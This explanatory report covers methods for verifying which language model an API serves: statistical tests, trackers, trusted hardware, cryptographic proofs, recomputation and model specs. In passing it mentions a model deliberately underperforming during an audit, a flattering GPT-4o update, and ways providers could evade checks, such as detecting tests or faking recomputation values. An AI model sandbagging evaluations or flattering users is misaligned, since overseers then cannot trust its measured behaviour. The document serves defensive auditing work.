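$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The function $k$, called a *kernel*, measures how similar two answers are. The first term is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, the second between two answers from the API, and the third between one answer from each. If the reference and the API are the same model, the terms cancel. The test averages the result over all prompts.

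The kernel that worked best lines up two answers and counts the positions where they have the same token. For example, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" match in two of three positions.

Suppose the answer to a prompt is always "yes" or "no", and let $k$ be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and the API 60%. Two answers from the reference match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, two from the API with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The discrepancy is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$.

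Two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, compute the discrepancy again, and repeat this many times. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% *significance level*, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model has not changed. The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's *power*.

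In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical mark in their text). It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in numerical precision. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but detected a swap between two Llama models only about three times in four.

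They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta had released the weights, so they could run the original models as a reference. To be fair to providers, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the original at both full and half precision. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

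All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. On one set of prompts, the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A different way of choosing tokens could also change the answers a lot, so this doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. A failed test also doesn't mean that the answers were worse. On a programming benchmark, the size of the discrepancy only moderately predicted the difference in accuracy.

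Liang has a conflict of interest, having co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the researchers didn't share their results with any provider before publication. They released their code and data, so others can check the results.

Harmless differences can also trigger the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face in every trial. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

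### How a weaker model disappears in the average

Many real faults affect only some requests, which makes them harder to detect. Suppose a good model gets 80% of a tester's questions right and a weaker one gets 60%. If a share $\rho$ of requests goes to the weaker model, the tester should expect a score of

$$0.8\,(1-\rho) + 0.6\,\rho$$

If 16% of requests were misrouted, as at the peak of Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025, the score would fall from 80% to 76.8%. If 0.8% were misrouted, as for most of that month, it would fall to 79.84%.

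To tell an old score $p_1$ from a new score $p_2$, the tester needs roughly this many questions before the change and the same number after it:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from asking for 80% power.

| Share of requests sent to the weaker model | Expected score | Questions needed in each period |
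|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | About 80 |
| 16% | 76.8% | About 2,600 |
| 0.8% | 79.84% | About 980,000 |

The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the share, so a share 20 times smaller takes nearly 400 times as many. The last comparison would cost about $12,000 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, with 100 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, each question would also need its own session.

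The tester needs far fewer questions if the good model gets almost all of them right. If it gets 99% right and the weaker model gets 79%, the gap is still 20 points, but the scores vary much less by chance. The tester then needs about 380 questions per period to detect 16% misrouting and about 66,000 to detect 0.8%, which is still more than most hobbyists can manage.

Comparing text instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) took two Llama models, mixed each model's answers with answers from a quantized copy, and applied the MMD test to the mixtures. For the larger model, when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag the original model by mistake. For the smaller model, the test performed poorly even when every answer came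 from the copy.

Some shortcuts were no better. Earlier work had trained classifiers to tell different models apart by their style with about 98% accuracy. Cai and colleagues' classifiers, trained to distinguish original from quantized versions of the same model, were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model about its size or quantization produced reliable answers in under 5% of cases. Benchmark scores also barely differed between versions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

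### Looking for individual answers that don't fit

Testers who have the model's weights can do better, because they can calculate how likely the model was to write each answer. Zhu and colleagues ask the API for one answer to each of 100 prompts and generate 100 answers to each prompt on their own copy. They use the copy to find where each token in an answer ranked among the model's candidates, then combine these ranks into one score for the answer. If the API runs the same model, its scores should be spread evenly among the local ones, with about as many in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth. If they bunch up, the test rejects the hypothesis that the API runs the same model.

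With the same number of API requests, this *rank-based test* usually beat the MMD test. Averaged over every possible share of substituted answers, its power to detect a 4-bit copy of a Gemma model was 39%, compared with 21% for the MMD test. Both tests missed 8-bit copies of the Gemma and Mistral models almost completely. An 8-bit copy is close to the original, so users might not notice the difference either, but a provider could save money by serving one with little risk that these tests would detect it.

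Honest providers may also choose different temperatures, discourage repetition, or add a short system prompt, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, works out how far such settings could shift each test's result, then raises the threshold for an alarm until honest providers would rarely trigger one. With that threshold and 200 requests, the MMD and rank-based tests never detected a provider that substituted 10% of its answers.

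The proposed remedy relies on a difference between the two kinds of change. A provider's settings shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model contributes a few answers that look very odd coming from the advertised one. For each answer, the test calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ measures how surprising token $t$ is to the advertised model (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the surprise one would expect on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The test chooses whichever temperature brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero, which absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If honest scores followed a bell curve, only about one answer in 740 would.

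With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, this test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints with no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. Counting outliers suits rare substitutions because it doesn't average the few odd answers with the many normal ones.

But the test failed in one setting. *API-TAIL* reports trials in which an older Qwen model replaced 10% of the answers from a newer one, using requests like those of an ordinary user. When the older model came from an independent provider, the test caught it 69% of the time. When it came from the developer's own platform, the test never caught it, even with 400 requests. So the way a provider serves a substitute can hide it as effectively as the choice of substitute. The authors also adapted the rival tests themselves, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison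 yet.

### Token probabilities and near-ties

All these tests use dozens or hundreds of answers. Some APIs also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the one token the software sampled.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat this several times. The log probabilities wobble from one request to the next because of the serving layer, so the researchers average them for each token and compare the averages:

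$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of different tokens observed. They judge whether $S$ is too large to be due to chance by shuffling the samples, as in the MMD test.

Prompting a model with the letter "x" can reveal a change in how it writes contracts or code, because training usually alters all the weights slightly, which changes the probabilities even for unrelated prompts. The method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the MMD test and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

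The researchers used the method to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They estimated that endpoints changed at average rates ranging from 0.8 times a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. These were likely changes, not necessarily confirmed by the providers, and the method can't distinguish new weights from a new chip or an edited system prompt. Still, anyone relying on one of these endpoints for a year can expect something behind it to change.

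This method depends on providers choosing to return log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic returned none. OpenAI has since withheld them for GPT-6 Astra.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can then switch the model's output from one token to the other.

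Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so the model picks each half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's share rises to $1/(1+e^{-0.05})$, or 51.2%, and it would take tens of thousands of answers to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%, and a dozen answers would be enough.

To find such prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs they tested. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with the next-best text-only method. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints serving 78 models.

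Border inputs need a low temperature, though, and OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra. So neither of the cheapest methods works as designed on one of the most widely used new models. Ordinary chat applications don't offer these controls either, so people testing ChatGPT or the Claude app have to compare many full answers instead.

### Resellers of closed models

Some third parties resell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often to people who can't easily buy it from the developer. A reseller can charge for an expensive model but send the request to a cheap one. Outsiders can't run GPT-5 themselves, but they can compare the reseller's answers with those from OpenAI's API.

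*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for three of these "shadow APIs". On mathematics and science questions, one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's. The researchers also identified models by their characteristic responses, and the two methods broadly agreed. They warn that passing the MMD test doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

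*KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. Models differ in which obscure facts they get right and which mistakes they consistently make. If the official model always gives the same wrong date for a minor battle, a reseller's copy should give that date too. Changing the system prompt or temperature has little effect on this knowledge, so the method should raise fewer false alarms. In a field study of six platforms, the researchers flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, most of them advertised as premium closed models.

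Seven out of 28 is a high rate, but it applies only to the platforms in the study, and the paper presents the result as grounds for further investigation. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a reseller's version differs from the developer's. It couldn't reveal a change the developer made, because the reference would change too.

### What the answers can't settle

All of these tests need a reference that the tester trusts. For an open-weight model, that can be a copy of the released weights. For Claude or ChatGPT, the only references are the developer's other services and answers saved from an earlier date. A tester with saved answers can show that the model has changed since then, but not that the earlier model was the one the developer had advertised. If Meta's experimental Maverick had been a closed model, consistent answers on LMArena would not have revealed that customers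 were getting a different version.

The reference also has to come from comparable conditions. Two subscribers can get different models on the same day because of an A/B test or sticky routing. A tester who compares their own answers from June with a friend's from July may be measuring the difference between the accounts. Testing several accounts side by side, before and after a suspected update, would separate account differences from changes over time, but it multiplies the cost.

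Topic-specific switches are the hardest case for random sampling. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic. The chance that $n$ random requests include at least one affected request is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. Even then the tester would have one weakened answer among 10,000, with no label on it. Someone who guessed the topic could ask about nothing else and get hundreds of affected answers, but they would still need to know how good the answers should have been. In that case the natural reference was Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use.

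A provider might also recognise tests and treat them differently from ordinary requests, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues take their prompts from real conversations. Evidence from the provider, such as a signed record of what its hardware ran, could answer some questions that no amount of sampling can.

A statistical test can't identify the cause of a difference or show whether it matters. Someone who finds a difference should read the old and new answers before accusing anybody. The missing space in the Mistral answers was obvious once Zhu's team looked for an explanation, and so was the reason GPT-4's programs had stopped running.

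### Public trackers

Several websites now test popular models on a schedule and publish the results. They have an advantage over a frustrated user with a hunch because their tests use the same kind of question every time and they have results from before anyone complained.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* tests Claude models twice a day on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science problems, using Claude Code with an ordinary subscription. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a larger programme that runs seven programming tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and a set of longer reasoning sessions daily. A third tracker, MarginLab, tests Claude Code daily on a selection of tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab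 describes itself as independent of the model developers.

A single day's score is of little use for detecting small changes. If a model normally gets 80% of 50 questions right, chance will often move its score by 10 points in either direction. By the formula above, comparing one run of 50 with another gives 80% power only for a drop of about 25 points. MarginLab's daily threshold of ±14% is about the margin to expect from 50 tasks when the model solves half of them. A forum user called that threshold "meaningless", which is a little harsh, since it accurately reflects how little a day's tests can show.

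Longer periods are much more informative. In the same discussion, qwesr123 reported that MarginLab showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. At 50 tasks a day, a month yields about 1,500 results, and a four-point difference between two such months would be hard to attribute to chance. But a monthly average can't show when a change happened, and it can miss a fault that lasts a few days, such as Anthropic's four-day limit on the length of Claude's answers in April 2026.

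Trackers also produce false alarms because they test so often. One that checks a model daily at the 5% significance level will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes, and one that follows 10 models will raise about 180. Stricter thresholds fix this but make small changes even harder to detect. AI Stupid Level at least lists its alarms from the past 30 days, so readers can see how frequent they are, and shows how close each detector is to raising one.

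The choice of what to test matters as much as the number of questions. MarginLab always installs the latest release of Claude Code, so it measures the product that customers use, including its system prompt and default settings. A tracker that called the API would have missed all three of the problems that Anthropic found in Claude Code in spring 2026. Even a tracker of Claude Code would probably have missed one of them, a caching bug that affected only sessions left idle. And when a tracker tests Claude Code, a drop in scores could come from the model, the program or both.

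People who run trackers also have to decide which data to exclude. *Did They Nerf Claude?* discloses that it removed 27 rows from its history. Six came from early runs with 200 questions instead of 50, and the other 21 came from runs in which the subscription reached its weekly limit or some answers didn't finish. Removing those 21 makes sense for measuring how well Claude answers, since an unfinished answer isn't a wrong one. But it also removes some days when the service worked badly, which a subscriber might count as a decline.

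Trackers are therefore most useful as a check on other evidence. If many users report a problem in the same week that a tracker's average falls, the reports and the drop both become more believable, and the tracker's saved answers may show what went wrong.

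## Proving which model ran: attestation and cryptographic proofs

People who sample a model's answers can only infer which model produced them. A provider could give them much better evidence, starting with a *cryptographic hash* of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

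Publishing the hash doesn't reveal the weights. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, far more than a 32-byte hash can hold. The only known way to recover the weights from the hash is to guess the whole file and hash the guess, which is infeasible for billions of numbers. But someone who suspected that a short text, such as a system prompt, was one of a few sentences could hash each of them and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the text before hashing it.

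A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the file had anything to do with a particular answer.

### From an audit to an answer

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that has a large model and a small one, a system prompt, safety classifiers and a router. The whole arrangement could work like this:

1. The auditor hashes each component, then hashes the results together. The combined hash is `e19b` (a real one would have 64 characters).
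2. The auditor signs a statement that lists the hashes, the tests and the date. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a *digital signature*, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.
3. The provider enters the statement in a public, append-only log. Each entry affects the log's overall hash, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of that hash can detect a deleted or altered entry.
4. The provider's servers attach a signed note to each answer. It contains `e19b` and the hashes of the question and the answer, so nobody can reuse it for a different answer.
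5. The user's software checks the signatures, finds `e19b` in the log and shows the date of the audit. If there is no match, it shows a warning.

The table shows the hashes after the provider changes only the prompt or only the router rules.

| Component | Audited version | New prompt | New router rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | `a41c` | `a41c` | `a41c` |
| System prompt | `7be0` | `20af` | `7be0` |
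| Classifiers | `93d2` | `93d2` | `93d2` |
| Router rules | `c5f8` | `c5f8` | `08d6` |
| Combined | `e19b` | `5d77` | `b360` |

If someone adds a line to the prompt, answers start arriving with a new identifier, `5d77`, and users get a warning unless the provider has logged the new version. If the version is logged, anyone can see that the weights are unchanged and only the prompt is different. The old audit doesn't cover the new prompt, but the auditor knows what to retest.

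A new router rule changes the combined hash to `b360`, even though both models stay the same. One rule can send two messages to different models, so the note should also identify the model that answered. A router that learns continuously, as GPT-5's did, would need a new log entry with every update. An A/B test would show up as two combined hashes in use on the same day.

The weak point is the fourth step, because a dishonest provider could attach `e19b` to an answer from any model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes such a receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing API answers, lists exact weights and hidden prompts among the things its signatures do not prove. The signatures are still useful for catching a reseller who alters requests on the way, and a provider that lied would leave behind a signed false statement.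 But users need stronger evidence than the provider's signature to know that the receipt is true.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that, in principle, even the machine's operator can't tamper with it. When the program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the result with a secret key that is supposed to be impossible to extract. The signed result is an *attestation*. If the attested software also hashes the weights and prompt it loads, the provider would have to break the hardware to attach the wrong hash to an answer.

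Apple built such a system mainly to protect privacy. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the system's servers run models for requests too complex for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple promises to log hashes of all the code that runs on them and to publish every production build for inspection. It protects the model files against tampering in the same way as the code. Before sending a request, the user's device automatically checks the servers' attested software against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.

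Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a build to publish the software, so outsiders may know that something changed before they can find out what. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, also points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Users therefore have to trust Apple as the maker of the hardware, even if they don't have to trust the staff who run the servers.

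*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links an audit to later answers, much as in the example above. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to a TEE, and the provider sends an encrypted model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the tests and publishes an attestation that connects the score to the hashes of the model and the tests. When users later chat with the model, another TEE loads the weights only if their hash matches the audited model's. Each answer comes with an attestation covering the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

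Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the model on a graphics processor (GPU) without a TEE. GPUs that support TEEs have since removed most of that extra cost. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that using a TEE lowered throughput by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100. For the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% with a careful setup and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so an independent test of the lower figure would be useful.

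The main drawback of hardware attestation is having to trust the chip maker's keys, firmware and physical security. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, warns that the technology's vulnerability record "grows every year". Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose whose attestation to believe. However, this increases the risk of leaking the model, since breaking any one of the TEEs would be enough.

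Attestation doesn't compare outputs, so small numerical differences between machines don't affect it. However, it can't reveal accidental bugs in the software. During Anthropic's token-selection bug of 2025, a trusted execution environment (TEE) would have correctly attested that the faulty software was running.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically that certain weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. Users of such a *zero-knowledge proof* rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof, and don't have to trust the provider or a chip maker.

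The provider first writes the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations between whole numbers. It then uses hashes to commit to all the intermediate results, so that it can't change them later. Finally, it must pass random checks that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

A simpler check shows why this can take much less work than repeating the calculation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. A client can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

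$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing $AB$ the ordinary way takes $n^3$. When $n$ is 3,000, the check takes about a thousandth as many multiplications. If the client does the arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Proof systems use related random checks on matrices that the client never sees.

The time needed to make these proofs has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prototype proves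 about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software processing the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Proving one request in 100 would therefore add roughly 70% to total GPU time. It also handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain.

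*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers longer texts and proves every token of a reply, including the random draws, which use a seed that the server didn't choose. Proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so for now it suits auditors of open-weight models.

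Both systems prove a version of the model that uses exact whole numbers, while providers normally use rounded decimals. The resulting small numerical differences are a serious problem. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies generated in the ordinary way, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider could therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve has a looser check, but it gives weaker assurance.

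A provider could avoid this by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg found that the integer version of the Qwen2.5 model picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time and predicted text somewhat less well. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. These differences may be acceptable, but customers would want to know about the change.

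Song instead leaves the provider's normal software in place and checks random pieces of its calculation, allowing for rounding. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, $k$ checks catch it with probability

$$1 - (1-\sigma)^k$$

If half the work is wrong, ten checks have a 99.9% chance of catching it. The design uses hundreds because a cheating provider could privately retry until it got a set of checks that missed the wrong work.

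Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale substitutions, such as sending a request to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computing. The first version leaves out external classifiers, so it couldn't show that a provider had changed its safety filter. Song demonstrated the method mainly on small models. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

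### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can rerun the model on a random sample of saved answers. If 0.8% of answers came from the wrong model and each recheck is reliable, about 375 rechecks would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one of those answers. An outsider comparing test scores could need nearly a million questions before the change and as many after it.

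Rechecking is also faster than generating, because the auditor can feed the finished text through the model in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often achieves three to five times the throughput of generation.

Different machines round differently, so the auditor can't demand identical numbers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares only the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer, because rounding errors affect large values least. The provider records these values once every 32 tokens in a 258-byte code. The auditor recomputes them and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in *exponent* (the part of a stored number that sets its scale), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

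In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. When they added hidden instructions to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every reply, there were at least 67. Replacing the model put at least 122 of the largest values in different places. The method could therefore catch a silent change to the prompt or the model, although Ong and colleagues expect small edits and light retraining to be much harder to detect.

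TOPLOC can't prove that the claimed model generated the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, run the expensive one over the finished text in a single pass, and submit the values from that pass. This saves money because the single pass costs less than generating the answer with the expensive model.

Karvonen and colleagues largely close this gap by having the provider and auditor share the random seed. The software can pick each token by finding the largest value of

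$$z_i + T g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random number fixed by the seed. The auditor uses the same random numbers, so the two should disagree only when tokens are nearly tied. If the provider's token trails the auditor's by 0.01, rounding can explain it, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at no extra computing cost to the provider. It had more trouble detecting a small change in temperature when the two sides used different GPUs.

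Some developers prefer to remove numerical differences altogether so that the auditor can check for an exact match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that a model's calculations usually repeat exactly under the same conditions, including the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab's routines for keeping the batch from affecting results originally reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version lowered that loss to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

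For open-weight models, anyone with suitable hardware can do the audit. For Claude or ChatGPT, the auditor would need the secret weights, the hidden prompt and users' conversations, so users would have to trust whoever got that access. The provider should also have to commit to its records before it learns which answers the auditor will check, or it could alter them afterwards. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes one such scheme and reports an overhead of no more than 2.1%.

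| | Trusted hardware | Cryptographic proof | Recomputed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what users must trust | The chip maker and the attested software | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software | An auditor with the weights |
| Measured cost | 1–8% of throughput with a good setup | About 40 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing | Very little for the provider, plus one pass per checked answer |
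| Effect of small numerical differences | None | Honest answers can fail an exact check | The auditor tolerates them, which can hide small changes |

Trusted hardware currently looks like the most practical option for a large closed chat product. Cai and colleagues also considered it the most robust defence against a provider that substitutes models in software. Cryptographic proofs take a lot of computation, so they may be best suited to occasional, high-stakes checks. For example, Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

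### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a known configuration ran doesn't show that the configuration behaves well. OpenAI could have logged the GPT-4o update of April 2025 correctly and attached a valid proof to every flattering reply. Users would have known to the hour when the model changed, which would have been very useful, but they would still have had to discover the flattery themselves.

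A signed audit also doesn't show that the tests were sound. A TEE can prove that a model got a certain score on certain questions, but those questions may have been too easy or, like OpenAI's that April, may have missed the problem. A model might also deliberately underperform during an audit.

The result also depends on what the hash covers. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic replies on old instructions added through other code, so a hash of the published prompt file might not have changed. The hash also has to cover the code that assembles the prompt. Similarly, a hash of the original weights alone could have missed Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

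A log entry can also be accurate without showing users what changed in a prompt. If the logged value goes from `7be0` to `20af`, they can see that the prompt changed, but not whether the provider fixed a spelling mistake or told the model to protect its owner. The provider still has to explain the change, and publishing the old and new prompts would let people check the explanation.

### Who offers this in late 2026

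Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the clearest example of attestation in a consumer product. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on its own TPU chips. For the first release, Google relied on an outside review of the design by NCC Group (2025) and left further attestation for later. The review covered the service's log and the attestation between its front end and the servers that run the model.

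According to *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*, an undated comparison, neither Apple's private cloud nor Meta's had fully reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile the source code and get exactly the attested software. Without them, an expert can read the code but can't fully confirm that it matches what the servers run.

These systems are mainly meant to keep user data private. The providers of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the ordinary Gemini app don't seem to attach proof of the model and its configuration to each answer. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions no current plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or any other lab.

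Lost performance can't fully explain why providers don't use trusted hardware, since many services could tolerate losing a few percent of throughput. The variety of chips may be a bigger obstacle. Song writes that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic was running some Claude models on TPUs in 2025. Google's service suggests, however, that TPUs can at least be part of an attested system. Cai and colleagues point out that providers would also need to open their serving software to inspection and give users a reliable way to get the correct hashes.

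## What published model specifications say about updates and routing

A developer's model specification describes how its models ought to behave, which a proof of which model ran doesn't show. The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that have such documents, and says OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's specification, *Claude's constitution*, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it. OpenAI now keeps a better public record of changes to its specification than of changes to its models.

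### Which models the documents cover

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the 27 October edition of the Model Spec that it covers "the models that power OpenAI's products, including the API platform". The same rules therefore apply whichever model ChatGPT's router or safety system selects, although the clause mentions neither routing nor updates. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI also stopped calling the model "the assistant" in the document and began calling it "GPT". That name could refer to any model in the range.

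OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product". The product also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. The article does not discuss routers or what notice users should get when OpenAI replaces a model. Several of the changes that annoyed users most were to the product rather than the model. For example, OpenAI probably did not break any rule in the Spec when it accidentally shortened ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026.

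Anthropic says it wrote its constitution for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. The Decoder gives Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as examples of models the constitution covers, so it presumably also covers the Opus models that take over flagged requests to Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it shares Fable 5's weights but isn't a general-access model. Models that Anthropic uses only internally also seem to fall outside the constitution's stated scope.

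### Why deployed models fall short

Neither company claims that its models fully comply. OpenAI repeated this when it released the current edition on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI had given four reasons in March:

- Training can lag behind edits to the Spec.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it.
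- Training can't cover every situation that comes up in real use.
- A model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then fail in a new situation.

OpenAI usually aims for its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. When ChatGPT breaks a rule, OpenAI may therefore not have trained the model to follow it yet. OpenAI calls it a "serious bug" when training teaches the opposite of what the Spec requires, but says it may fix the mismatch by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, since a rule can turn out to be bad, but this option means that users can't count on OpenAI to bring the model back to the original rule.

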